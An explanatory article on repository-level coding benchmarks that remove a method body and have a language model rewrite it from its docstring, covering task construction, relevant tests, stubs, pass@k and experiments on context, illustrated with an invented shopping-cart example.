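# Coding benchmarks that remove a method and ask a model to rewrite it from its documentation

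## The task and the terms needed to describe it

A programming benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model, an AI system that produces text, can write software. For some benchmarks, researchers take a real, working project and delete the code inside one method, but keep the method's name and documentation. A model writes the missing code, and the researchers insert it into the project and run the project's tests to see whether it works. Researchers turned to these tasks because most code in real projects depends on other code nearby, and the older, puzzle-like benchmarks contained almost no such code.

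### A shop with an empty method

Take an invented online shop. Its *repository*, meaning the complete set of the project's files with its tests and history, contains a file for the shopping cart:

```python
# shop/cart.py
from shop import pricing

class Cart:
    def __init__(self, member=False):
        self.member = member
        self.items = []            # pairs: price in cents, quantity

    def add(self, price, quantity=1):
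        self.items.append((price, quantity))

    def total(self):
        """Return the amount to pay, in cents, after the
        10% member discount where it applies."""
        # body removed
```

A *method*, or *function*, is a named block of code that takes inputs and returns a result or changes something. Python programmers use "method" only for functions that belong to a class, such as `Cart`, but benchmark papers mostly use the two words interchangeably. The *target method* is `total`, whose body the builders have deleted. They kept its *signature*, the line `def total(self):`, which gives the name and the inputs, and its *docstring*, the documentation between the triple quotation marks.

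The shop's developers had originally written two lines there. That original body is the *reference implementation*:

```python
subtotal = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in self.items)
return pricing.apply_discount(subtotal, self.member)
```

The second line calls a helper from another file:

```python
# shop/pricing.py
def apply_discount(subtotal, member):
    """Take 10% off for members who spend 5000 cents or more."""
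    if member and subtotal >= 5000:
        return subtotal - subtotal // 10
    return subtotal
```

The reference implementation uses `apply_discount`, so this helper is a *dependency* of the target method. The *context* consists of the parts of the project that the experimenters show the model along with the task, and it determines whether the model knows about the helper. A model shown only `cart.py` can tell from the import line that `pricing` exists, but the 5,000-cent threshold is not in that file.

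Two tests cover the method:

```python
def test_large_member_order():
    cart = Cart(member=True)
    cart.add(3000, 2)
    assert cart.total() == 5400

def test_small_member_order():
    cart = Cart(member=True)
    cart.add(2000)
    assert cart.total() == 2000
```

Suppose one model, with both files as context, answers like this:

```python
subtotal = 0
for price, quantity in self.items:
    subtotal += price * quantity
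return pricing.apply_discount(subtotal, self.member)
```

The wording differs from the reference implementation, the behaviour does not, and both tests pass. Another model, with `cart.py` alone, writes:

```python
subtotal = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in self.items)
if self.member:
    subtotal -= subtotal // 10
return subtotal
```

This code is tidy, and a hurried reviewer might well approve it, but it fails one of the two tests. It correctly returns 5400 for the large order. For the small order it returns 1800 instead of 2000, because it doesn't use the helper and gives every member the discount. Scoring is all or nothing, so the whole answer is marked wrong.

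The shop will have many other tests, such as those for its search page or login. If the builders disable `total` and run everything again, the two tests above change from pass to fail, but the login tests do not. Tests whose results change in this way are the *relevant tests*, and the benchmark uses only these to grade the answer. A *false pass* is a wrong answer that passes the relevant tests. For example, an answer that used `> 5000` instead of `>= 5000` in the discount rule would pass both tests but overcharge a member whose order comes to exactly 5,000 cents. A *false fail* is a right answer that fails a relevant test, for instance because the test checks for a log entry missing from the docstring.

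Real models make the same kind of mistake. *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that had to delete and recreate a project's cache directories. Given only the signature and docstring, GPT-4 looped over `self.cache_directories`, a field that did not exist. The same file contained two functions that return the directories. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the code above the target method as well, it called those functions and got the method right.

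### HumanEval and the pass@k score

With HumanEval, it became standard to judge a model's code by running it instead of comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to existing problem sets. Each problem has a signature, a docstring, a reference body and an average of 7.7 tests. One asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from 0, so `[5, 8, 7, 1]` gives 12. Some problems are comparable to simple job-interview questions.

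Each HumanEval problem contains everything a model needs to solve it. HumanEval is therefore a *self-contained* (or *snippet-level*) benchmark, whereas the shop task belongs to a *repository-level* one, where the answer has to work inside an existing project. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. By 2024 the best models scored about 90%, according to *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The problems are still in use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of how the wording of a request affects the code, used HumanEval+, an extended edition with many more tests.

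The usual score, on HumanEval and on most of its repository-level successors, is *pass@k*: the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes all its tests. Simply making *k* attempts and looking gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number *n* of answers per task, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

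The denominator is the number of ways to pick *k* answers from all *n*, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick *k* from the failures only. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all failures.

Suppose a model writes ten answers for `Cart.total` and three of them pass. For *k* = 1, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For *k* = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five answers, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues prove that estimating pass@5 from pass@1 as 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83 here, is biased. That formula treats the five picks as if the same answer could be picked twice. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If all ten answers to a second task failed, the two tasks together would score 0.15 on pass@1 and 0.46 on pass@5.

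Pass@*k* with a high *k* can overstate how useful a model is to a programmer waiting for a suggestion. It counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* answers passes the tests, but the programmer usually has no tests for picking out that answer. A version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but when Chen and colleagues used the model's own confidence to choose one of the 100, the figure was 44.5%. Repository-level benchmarks mostly report pass@1, often from a single answer, which the model generates by taking its most probable continuation at every step.

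### From Concode to PolyCodeEval

The task of rewriting a removed method from its documentation is older than HumanEval. *Mapping Language to Code in Programmatic Context* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2018) introduced Concode, a collection of more than 100,000 Java methods with their documentation comments. The paper's model received the comment and the names and types of the other variables and methods in the class, but no code from other files. One of the paper's examples, which resembles the shop example, is a method `inc()` with the comment "Increment this vector". Knowing that the class already has an `add()` method helps a great deal, because the answer can then be a call to `add(1)`.

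Concode did not run the generated code. Iyer and colleagues instead scored answers by exact match with the original, which their best model achieved for 8.6% of methods, and by BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences borrowed from machine translation. Exact match would give the loop version of `total` a zero, the same as the version that undercharges members on small orders. BLEU is more lenient but not much more informative. On HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably.

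Two benchmarks from 2023 use functions from real projects and check the model's code by running tests. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced RepoEval, part of which asks a model to complete function bodies of 3 to 30 lines and checks them with the projects' own tests. It is a borderline member of the family because the task is to continue existing code, and not every function was guaranteed to have a description. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) required a description for each function. It also provided the main argument for moving beyond self-contained problems, reporting that more than 70% of functions in the 100 most popular Java and 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub used something beyond the language's built-in features and standard libraries.

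The name "repository-level code generation" comes from a Peking University group, which published two benchmarks in 2024. The larger, *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), uses descriptions written by developers. The smaller, EvoCodeBench, draws on recently created projects, and its builders planned to update it about every six months. The same version of GPT-4, given the code around the target method as context, reached a pass@1 of 53.0% on DevEval and 20.7% on EvoCodeBench, so pass rates from different benchmarks in this family are not interchangeable.

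REPOCOD followed in October 2024, with longer functions from much larger projects. Liang and colleagues tested ten models, all now two years old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none passed 30% of the tasks. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues extended the task to five programming languages in *PolyCodeEval*, the newest of these benchmarks. Their best result was 71.7%, from GPT-5.4 with a search step that fetched related code from the repository. Without that step, it scored 48.8%. They did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so a higher score is probably possible.

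| Benchmark | Built by | Year | Languages | Removed-method tasks | Author of the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concode | Iyer and colleagues | 2018 | Java | 2,000 in the test set | original developers |
| RepoEval | Zhang and colleagues | 2023 | Python | 373 | none added |
| CoderEval | Yu and colleagues | 2023 | Python, Java | 460 | original developers; second version by hired engineers |
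| DevEval | Li and colleagues | 2024 | Python | 1,874 (later papers count 1,825) | hired developers |
| EvoCodeBench | Li and colleagues | 2024 | Python | 275 in the first release | GPT-4 |
| REPOCOD | Liang and colleagues | 2024 | Python | 980 | original developers |
| PolyCodeEval | Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Python, Java, Go, C++, JavaScript | 2,324 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

### Neighbouring tasks

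Several other benchmarks also use real projects but set a different task. If the builders had hidden only the last line of `total`, the task would be *line completion*, which Zhang and colleagues also included in RepoEval and scored by text match. *Issue fixing* starts from a complaint, for example from a member who spent exactly 5,000 cents and got no discount. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark of this type, the model receives the text of such a report and the entire codebase, and has to find the faulty code itself. The developers' own repairs changed 1.7 files and 3 functions on average. In a *whole-project* task, none of the shop's code exists yet. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a product description, a list of required interfaces and an empty folder to an *agent*, a model that works in steps with tools such as file search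 and test runs.

Work on both of these larger tasks has moved quickly. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) dropped a widely used edition of SWE-bench because of growing *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. On Zero2Repo, the strongest set-up, built on GPT-6 Astra, produced projects that passed every hidden test in 15 of 17 cases. A model that rewrites `Cart.total` has a smaller task than either of these, because the benchmark's builders have shown it exactly where the code goes, and the shop's developers have already decided what the method takes in, what it must return and which helpers it can use.

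## How tasks are made from a working project

Builders of these benchmarks mostly follow the same procedure. REPOCOD (Liang et al., 2024) has 980 tasks from 11 Python projects. It is the simplest example because its documentation and tests all come from the projects' own developers.

### From repository to graded answer

Liang and colleagues started with projects that had at least 2,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code. Stars are users' bookmarks, so they measure popularity rather than quality. But popular projects usually have working tests, which are needed to turn a method into a task.

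The builders also have to install each project and the outside software it needs, which often goes wrong. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes this stage for another benchmark, R2E. Its team installed 429 projects, some of them partly by hand, and the resulting disk image took up more than 400 gigabytes.

REPOCOD kept only those methods in the installed projects that had a docstring of more than ten lines. `Cart.total`, the method in the invented shop, has a two-line docstring, so it would not have qualified.

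Next, the builders disable each method in turn to find its relevant tests. A REPOCOD task has about 314 of them on average, still far fewer than the full test suites contain. Liang and colleagues cut the testing time from 216.9 hours to 22.6 by running only the relevant tests.

The builders then delete the body. Python does not allow an empty method, so they add a placeholder. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), a collection of training tasks for agents, uses the do-nothing statement `pass` and a comment with an instruction to implement the method. In *ReCUBE* (2026), a more drastic version of the task, the builders empty every function in a file and also delete the file's import lines. In the shop, this would remove the line from which a model reading `cart.py` could learn that `pricing` exists.

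Even after the body is deleted, a model or its search tool may find clues to it elsewhere in the repository. The shop's tests, for example, contain the amounts 5400 and 2000, which reveal a good deal about the discount rule. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) reports that the released code of RepoScope, an earlier search method, left the target method's tests in the repository, and that this may have inflated its scores. In the paper's own comparison, no search method could use test files or files without code.

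Before testing any model, the builders put the reference implementation back and confirm that it passes the tests. When the tests are the project's own, this check mainly catches mistakes in the script that inserts the code, such as wrong indentation, which in Python can change what the code does or stop it from running.

The model's answer then goes through the same script. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) describes this last step for a suite of tasks built from Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. The suite's script takes the last block of code in the model's reply, inserts it into the source file and runs the tests linked to that method. If the script can't find or read the code, the answer fails, even if the code is good.

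### Two ways to disable a method

The relevant tests depend on how the builders disable the method. Let $P$ be the original project, $T$ its tests and $m$ the target method. A *stub* is a dummy body that replaces the real one, and $P_{m \to s}$ is the project with stub $s$ in place of the body of $m$. The relevant tests are then

$$R_s(m) = \{\, t \in T : t \text{ passes on } P \text{ and } t \text{ fails on } P_{m \to s} \,\}$$

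REPOCOD's stub raises an error as soon as anything calls the method. The stub in the Django suite returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", and lets the program carry on. For the shop, the two stubs look like this:

```python
def total(self):
    raise Exception("disabled")    # as in REPOCOD

def total(self):
    return None                    # as in the Django suite
```

Suppose that the shop also prints receipts, and that its developers have written two more tests:

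```python
# shop/receipt.py
def make_receipt(cart):
    return {"lines": len(cart.items), "total": cart.total()}

# tests
def test_receipt_counts_lines():
    cart = Cart()
    cart.add(2000)
    assert make_receipt(cart)["lines"] == 1

def test_empty_cart_is_free():
    assert not Cart().total()
```

The receipt test calls `make_receipt`, which runs `total`, but the test checks only the number of lines. The empty-cart test checks the amount, but only loosely, because `not` accepts `None` as well as 0.

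| Test | Original project | Stub raises an error | Stub returns `None` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large member order | pass | fail | fail |
| Small member order | pass | fail | fail |
| Receipt counts lines | pass | fail | pass |
| Empty cart is free | pass | fail | pass |
| Login | pass | pass | pass |
| **Relevant tests** | | **4** | **2** |

If the method raises an error, every test that runs it counts as relevant, whether or not the test checks the result. The exception is when the code around the call catches the error and continues, because the test may then still pass. If the method returns `None` instead, a test counts as relevant only if the missing value changes whether it passes. This excludes the receipt test, which couldn't be used to distinguish a right amount from a wrong one. It also excludes the empty-cart test, even though an answer that added a delivery charge to empty carts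 would fail that test and pass the two member tests.

A test can also fail when the stub returns `None` without checking the amount. If `make_receipt` divided the total by 100 to print it in euros, the division would fail on `None`, and the receipt test would count as relevant under both stubs.

Researchers in software testing met the same problem earlier, when they studied how much of a program its tests check. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) call a method *covered* if at least one test runs some path through its body. They call it *required* if the tests also detect at least one of its effects, such as the value it returns or a change it makes to an object. A method that is covered but not required is *pseudo-tested*, so its whole body can be removed without any test failing. In their example, a list keeps a version number,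 and adding an item calls a method that increases it. The only test adds an item and checks that the list has one element, so it runs the version method without checking the version number.

REPOCOD's error stub finds methods that tests run, but on its own it does not exclude pseudo-tested ones, which are run by tests that don't check what they do. A model could answer `return None` for such a method and pass every relevant test. Shibaev and colleagues prevent this by dropping any method that can be replaced with `return None` without making a test fail. It is uncertain how often this difference matters for REPOCOD. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an earlier study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%. The share is probably lower among methods with long docstrings in popular projects.

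A more careful procedure would use several stubs, each returning a different value. Vera-Pérez and colleagues try 0 and 1 for methods that return a whole number, and an empty string and "A" for methods that return text. They call a method pseudo-tested only if no test fails with any of the replacements. If `total` returned 1, the empty-cart test would fail, but the receipt test would still pass with either number. Counting every test that fails with at least one of the two stubs would give three relevant tests, the same three that check the amount. The procedure is easier in Java, where every method declares the type of value it returns, than in Python, where developers often leave the type out.

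"Tests per task" is therefore a poor basis for comparing benchmarks. In the shop example, the same method has either four relevant tests or two, depending on the stub. REPOCOD's average of 314 counts tests that run the target method, but an unknown number of them, like the receipt test, check something else. HumanEval's average of 7.7 counts tests that people wrote specifically for the target function.

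The way a project organises its tests can raise the count further. One task in REPOCOD, the dataset published as *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, concerns a clustering method in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Its relevant tests include some from a file of common checks that scikit-learn runs on all of its learning algorithms. The test software counts each combination of algorithm and check as a separate test, so a helper that many algorithms share could have hundreds of relevant tests, even if nobody wrote any of them to test that helper.

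### Benchmarks that use the projects' own tests

The function part of RepoEval has a simpler design than REPOCOD. Zhang and colleagues looked for Python projects created after January 1, 2022, with more than 100 stars and explicit unit tests. Because running tests takes time, they chose small projects that were easy to install. The six projects they used have 14 to 66 source files each, and the unit tests cover all 373 target functions. One project, tracr, supplied 146 of these functions, so the overall score depends heavily on how well a model handles that project.

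For CoderEval, Yu and colleagues took the five projects with the most stars under each of 14 common GitHub tags, such as "json" and "music". They kept functions that had an English comment and passed their original tests, and then asked experienced engineers to pick those that developers often need. To find the tests for each function, Yu and colleagues analysed the source code to map which functions call which, and selected every test from which a chain of calls leads to that function. This is quicker than disabling each function and rerunning the whole suite, but it can select a test that never reaches the function, for example because the call sits in a branch that the test does not take.

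Yu and colleagues also measured *branch coverage*, the share of a function's branches, such as the two sides of an `if`, that the tests run. Where it was below 100%, the paper's first author wrote more tests by hand. In the shop, `apply_discount` has one `if`, and the two member tests together run both sides. The answer with `> 5000` in place of `>= 5000` would still pass, because full branch coverage does not require a test at the exact threshold.

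To build DevEval, Li and colleagues downloaded 500 projects from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, taking 50 from each of ten popular topics. They extracted 590,365 functions and kept 3,764 for which they could run tests that accepted the reference implementation and rejected wrong programs. Thirteen developers then wrote a new description of each function's purpose, inputs and outputs, and a second developer checked each draft. Most of the manual effort went into writing these descriptions, which took about 674 hours, or 14 minutes for each of the 2,846 functions that remained after this stage. From these, Li and colleagues selected 1,874 so that the proportions of functions with and without dependencies matched those in the 500 projects.

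### Benchmarks that generate their tests

Most functions on GitHub have no good tests. The builders of R2E, first published in 2024, therefore had a language model write them. Language models are unreliable at predicting what a complicated function should return, but the original function is available and can supply the answer. So the generated test only has to choose inputs, run both the original and the model's version on them, and compare the results. For the shop, such an *equivalence test* might look like this:

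```python
def test_equivalence():
    for price in [0, 2000, 4999, 5000, 6000]:
        cart = Cart(member=True)
        cart.add(price)
        assert new_total(cart) == original_total(cart)
```

The test contains no expected amounts. Because it happens to include an order of exactly 5,000 cents, it would catch the `> 5000` mistake that both of the developers' tests miss. However, this approach treats whatever the original code does as correct, including any bugs.

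The R2E team checked each generated test by comparing the original function with itself, and only about half of the tests passed. When GPT-4-Turbo was given the function together with the code it depends on, 50.0% of the tests were valid for functions that depended only on their own file, and 46.3% for functions that also needed other files. When it was given the function alone, the figures fell to 41.4% and 32.1%. Many of the invalid tests used arguments of the wrong type or asked for attributes that did not exist. In a quarter of the failures, the comparison itself went wrong. Jain explains that checking for simple equality is often too crude, and that a test may need to compare particular attributes of an object instead. The shop's `Cart` class has this problem, because two separate carts with identical contents are not equal in Python unless the developers have defined equality for carts.

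R2E's final benchmark has 246 tasks from 137 projects, selected from 2,073 candidate functions. Each task has 11.5 tests on average, with average branch coverage of 92.2%.

R2E still requires a working installation of each whole project. *REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by moving the test out of the project. It copies the target function and the project code it calls into a separate script, the *sandbox*, and a language model joins the pieces with as few edits as possible. If the function contacts an outside service, the language model writes a stand-in for that service. One example replaces a paid text-generation service with a small class that returns the user's message with "mock_" in front of it. The model under evaluation still sees the original repository, and only the grading takes place in the sandbox.

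Moving code in this way can change what it does, so Xie and colleagues filtered the results. For the evaluation set, they kept a function only if its copy had the same syntax tree as the original, meaning the same code apart from layout and comments. Its tests also had to reach 100% branch coverage, and GPT-4o had to judge them correct and reasonable. In a trial on 20 examples, GPT-4o approved the tests of ten, and human judges agreed with it on nine. The filters reduced 1,043 functions to 296. As a further check, the researchers gave 27 tasks to nine computer-science students, who solved 81.5% of them.

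From the same starting projects, Xie and colleagues obtained 7,415 training functions with their own method and only 744 with R2E's. *Hybrid-Gym* reuses their sandboxes to train agents. Its script renames the agent's function and runs it against the original. But a sandbox can also produce false fails that would not occur in the full project, because it contains only the project code that the reference implementation needs. For example, if the shop had another helper that computed the same discount, an answer that called that helper would work in the shop but crash in the sandbox.

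| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Length of the original body | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval, function part | 373 | Python | 3 to 30 lines | project's developers |
| CoderEval | 230 and 230 | Python and Java | average 32.0 lines (Python), 10.2 (Java) | project's developers, with additions by the first author |
| DevEval | 1,874 | Python | no fixed range; empty functions excluded | project's developers |
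| R2E | 246 | Python | average 10.5 lines, 127 tokens | GPT-4-Turbo; comparison with the original |
| REPOCOD | 980 | Python | average 332 tokens | project's developers |
| RepoST, evaluation set | 296 | Python | average 9.9 lines, 103 tokens | language model; comparison with the original in a sandbox |
| Django suite, test set | 359 | Python | average 9.3 lines, median 4 | project's developers |

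Measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, REPOCOD's methods are two and a half to just over three times as long as those in R2E and RepoST.

### Code that the filters exclude

Each requirement in these procedures excludes some kinds of code, and the largest excluded group is probably code without documentation. Of the 359 methods in the Django test set, 78% had no documentation, although Django is a mature and widely used project. Shibaev and colleagues could include them only because they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write the missing docstrings. A rule like REPOCOD's is much stricter. It requires more than ten lines of documentation, while the median method in the Django set is itself only four lines long. The methods that meet it are probably those a library offers to outside users, since developers seldom write that much about a small internal helper.

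The requirement for tests removes even more. For DevEval, 3,764 of the 590,365 extracted functions, or 0.6%, got past the testing stage. Some of the rest had tests that the builders could not get to run. A DevEval score therefore describes a model's performance on a small and unusually well-tested part of those projects. Li and colleagues matched the dependencies in their final selection to those in the 500 projects, but this cannot show whether the functions without usable tests would have been harder to write.

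Some code is missing from these benchmarks because it is slow or awkward to test. Zhang and colleagues avoided large projects. R2E and RepoST used keyword searches to drop functions that use cloud services or GPUs, the processors that run most machine-learning software. REPOCOD saved test time by running fewer tests for each answer, so it did not need to remove slow methods. But finding the relevant tests still requires running a project's tests with each method disabled.

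Some builders also removed difficult tasks on purpose. Yu and colleagues required functions to use fewer than ten names from the surrounding project, because they thought a benchmark should not contain functions too difficult for every model. This limit, set in 2023, excludes the heavily connected code on which newer models might differ most. During manual inspection, the R2E team avoided very long or complex functions with many unusual special cases, because these are hard to describe precisely in a docstring.

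## How these tasks differ from self-contained problems

Models score much lower on repository-level benchmarks than on self-contained ones. In 2024, the best models solved about 90% of HumanEval, but GPT-4o solved 11% of REPOCOD's tasks when given only the signature and docstring. It solved about 27% when it also saw some of the project's code. Missing context explains part of this gap, but less than readers might expect from the term "repository-level".

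### Three classes of task

Liang and colleagues sort tasks by what the reference implementation uses. In a *self-contained* task, it uses only the language's built-in features and published libraries. In a *same-file* task, it also uses functions or classes from its own file. In a *cross-file* task, it uses functions or classes from other files in the project.

In the shop, `apply_discount` would be a self-contained task, because it only compares and subtracts numbers. `Cart.total` would be a cross-file task, because it calls `apply_discount` from `pricing.py`. If `Cart` had another method that returned `self.total() / 100` to give the price in euros, that method would be a same-file task.

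These classes describe the developers' solution, but a model may find a different one. For example, if it guessed the 5,000-cent threshold, it could write the discount rule directly into `total` and pass the tests without calling the helper.

The boundaries also depend on what researchers count as a dependency. Liang and colleagues count functions and classes. `Cart.add` appends a pair to `self.items` and calls nothing from the project, so it is probably self-contained by their definition, although nobody could write it without knowing the name `items`. For CoderEval, Yu and colleagues use a six-level scale: built-in features, the standard library, public packages, the same class, the same file and other files. On that scale, `Cart.add` depends on its class. HumanEval covers only the first two levels.

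Liang and colleagues compared three benchmarks using their own classes:

| Benchmark | Self-contained | Same-file | Cross-file | Number of cross-file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval (Python part) | 36.5% | 53.5% | 10.0% | 23 |
| DevEval | 27.5% | 41.2% | 31.3% | about 571 |
| REPOCOD | 31.1% | 18.1% | 50.8% | 498 |

The reference implementation calls nothing outside its own file in 90% of CoderEval's Python tasks, 69% of DevEval's and 49% of REPOCOD's. A model could therefore do well on CoderEval without looking at a second file. Even a cross-file task may need very little of the project. For example, `total` needs one helper of a few lines. REPOCOD has the largest share of cross-file tasks, but 65% of all its reference implementations use at most two of the project's own functions.

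A realistic benchmark should include some self-contained functions, since they make up about 27% of the functions in the 500 projects studied for DevEval. CoderEval is less typical of real code because its functions have fewer dependencies. In an early version of DevEval, Li and colleagues counted an average of 3.22 per function in those 500 projects and 1.75 in CoderEval, whose builders had left out heavily connected functions.

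### REPOCOD's experiments with context

Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 980 tasks with six different kinds of context. It wrote one answer per task each time. Apart from the signature and docstring, it saw one of the following:

- **nothing else**
- **the current file**, without the body of the target method
- **keyword search results**, meaning functions from the project that share words with the signature and docstring, with rare words counting for more
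- **embedding search results**, meaning functions that a second model, which turns text into lists of numbers, places close to the signature and docstring in meaning
- **the called functions**, meaning those that the reference implementation calls, together with up to 1,024 tokens of the code just above the target method
- **ideal search results**, from an embedding search that also used the reference implementation as part of the query

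A programmer could not use either of the last two in practice, because both require the finished solution. They show how much the model's results might improve with a better search.

| Context shown to GPT-4o | Self-contained | Same-file | Cross-file | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Current file | 39.3% | 35.0% | 16.3% | 26.8% |
| Keyword search | 39.3% | 31.1% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
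| Embedding search | 44.6% | 36.7% | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| Called functions | 35.1% | 31.1% | 12.2% | 22.8% |
| Ideal search | 45.2% | 34.5% | 16.3% | 28.6% |

Each of these kinds of context at least doubled the overall score. Cross-file tasks gained the most in relative terms but remained the hardest in every row. One likely reason is that they depend on other files. Another is that their reference implementations are longer, averaging 441 tokens, compared with 234 for self-contained tasks and 192 for same-file tasks. A third is that almost half of them (237 of 498) come from scikit-learn. With embedding search, GPT-4o solved only 13.7% of all scikit-learn tasks but 58.1% of those from Flask, a small web framework.

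The search methods seldom found the functions that the reference implementation calls. Keyword search found none of them for 73% of the tasks with dependencies. GPT-4o solved 20.3% of the tasks where the search found no dependencies, 16.4% where it found up to half, and 41.1% where it found more than half.

Finding most of the dependencies therefore seems to help, but these figures probably exaggerate the effect. If a method has only one dependency, a single lucky search result is enough, and methods with few dependencies are easier anyway. With embedding search, GPT-4o solved 36.3% of tasks with one dependency and 9.1% of those with five or more.

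Length made at least as much difference. Two-fifths of the benchmark's tasks have a reference implementation longer than 232 tokens, and GPT-4o with embedding search solved fewer than 10% of them. Its overall score of 27.0% implies that it solved between 38% and 45% of the shorter tasks.

### What context supplies besides dependencies

Two of these results are surprising if the purpose of context is to show the model which functions it can call. First, context helped with self-contained tasks, which call none of the project's functions. GPT-4o's score on them rose from 23.6% to 39.3% with the current file and to 44.6% with embedding search. In the "called functions" setting, the context for these tasks was only the code just above the target method, and that alone raised the score to 35.1%.

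Surprisingly, in all three classes, showing exactly the functions that the reference implementation calls worked less well than showing the current file.

A benchmark in three languages gives stronger evidence on this point. Li, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *MRG-Bench*, collected 383 tasks in Python, Java and Go from 22 projects, all created after January 2023. Every target method uses other functions from its project, so there are no self-contained tasks. GPT-4o solved 6.4% of them without context and 28.9% with up to 6,000 tokens of the target method's file. The team tried more kinds of context with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open model from 2023:

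| Context shown to DeepSeek-Coder-33B | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 6.4% |
| Signatures of the called functions | 8.7% |
| Full code of the called functions | 12.8% |
| Embedding search results | 12.9% |
| The target method's file | 22.2% |

Even the full code of the functions that the target method calls, given without the code around the method, raised the model's score by only 6.4 percentage points, compared with 15.8 for the method's file. Expanding the context from that file to as much as 100,000 tokens from the whole folder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in Java but lowered it slightly in Python and Go.

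The file probably helps because it shows the names and contents of fields such as `self.items`, and its import lines show which libraries the project uses. In the shop, it also shows that prices are whole numbers of cents. Other methods show how the developers check inputs and report errors, and some may be close enough to the target method to copy.

One of GPT-4o's correct answers on REPOCOD looks like such a copy. The task was to write `false_alarm_probability`, a method in the astronomy library Astropy that estimates how likely a signal is to be noise. GPT-4o's code matched the original except for the error messages, which referred to a "false alarm level". The docstring mentions a related method, `false_alarm_level`, so the model probably adapted that method, either from its context or from memory.

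Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks where a model had to complete a call to one of the project's own functions and got it right only with the help of retrieved code. Just 9% of the retrieved pieces came from files that the target file imports, where the called functions would normally be defined. 88% came from files that share at least one import with the target file, and these are likely to contain examples of similar work. Zhang and colleagues also observed that the most helpful pieces usually contained code like the missing code or showed how to use the function.

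MRG-Bench used five language models to judge whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed each time because it misunderstood *what* the method should do or because it didn't know *how* to do it. In more than 68% of the cases where at least four judges agreed, they decided it had misunderstood what to do. This fits the small benefit from showing models the functions that a method calls, which mostly help with how to do it. The evidence is weak, though, because one of the judges was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, and because it can be hard to say which kind of knowledge was missing. For example, the model that gave every shop member a discount misunderstood the rule because it had not seen the helper.

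### RepoExec and the use of dependencies

A model may also see the right functions and still write the wrong code. RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python tasks, tests this by including the reference implementation's direct dependencies in the prompt. The model does not have to search for anything. About 23% of the tasks are cross-file. Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, measured pass@1 together with a *dependency invocation rate*:

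$$\text{DIR} = \frac{|D_g \cap D_s|}{|D_s|}$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of dependencies in the reference implementation, and $D_g$ is the set of names the model's code uses. For `Cart.total`, a model scores 1 if it calls `apply_discount`, and 0 if it copies the discount rule into `total`, even if its code passes every test. Copying would leave two versions of the rule in the shop's code, and a developer who later changed one could easily forget the other.

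GPT-4o used 81% of the dependencies but solved only 37% of the tasks. With a differently worded prompt, it used 68% and solved 38%. So the model usually failed for some reason other than overlooking the functions it was meant to use. Models not trained to follow instructions tended to do comparatively well on the tests, but sometimes rewrote functions they had already been given.

Le Hai and colleagues also varied how much of each dependency the model saw. CodeLlama-13B-Python solved 38.7% of the tasks with the full code, 33.0% with signatures and docstrings, and 35.7% with signatures alone. Oddly, adding docstrings to the signatures lowered the score. They suggest that the model may have taken the functions without bodies as examples to follow.

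### How RepoCoder searches a project

A search tool that aims to find similar code has a difficulty at the start: the code it should match does not exist yet. RepoCoder, the method that Zhang and colleagues published together with the RepoEval benchmark, gets round this by having the model write a draft, which may be wrong, and searching with that. For whole functions, it works as follows:

1. Cut all the files in the project into overlapping pieces of 50 lines, each starting 10 lines after the previous one.
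2. Take the last 50 lines before the missing code as the query, and find the pieces most similar to it.
3. Put up to ten of these pieces into the prompt, with the most similar one last, and have the model write a draft.
4. Make a new query from the last 40 lines before the missing code and the first 10 lines of the draft.
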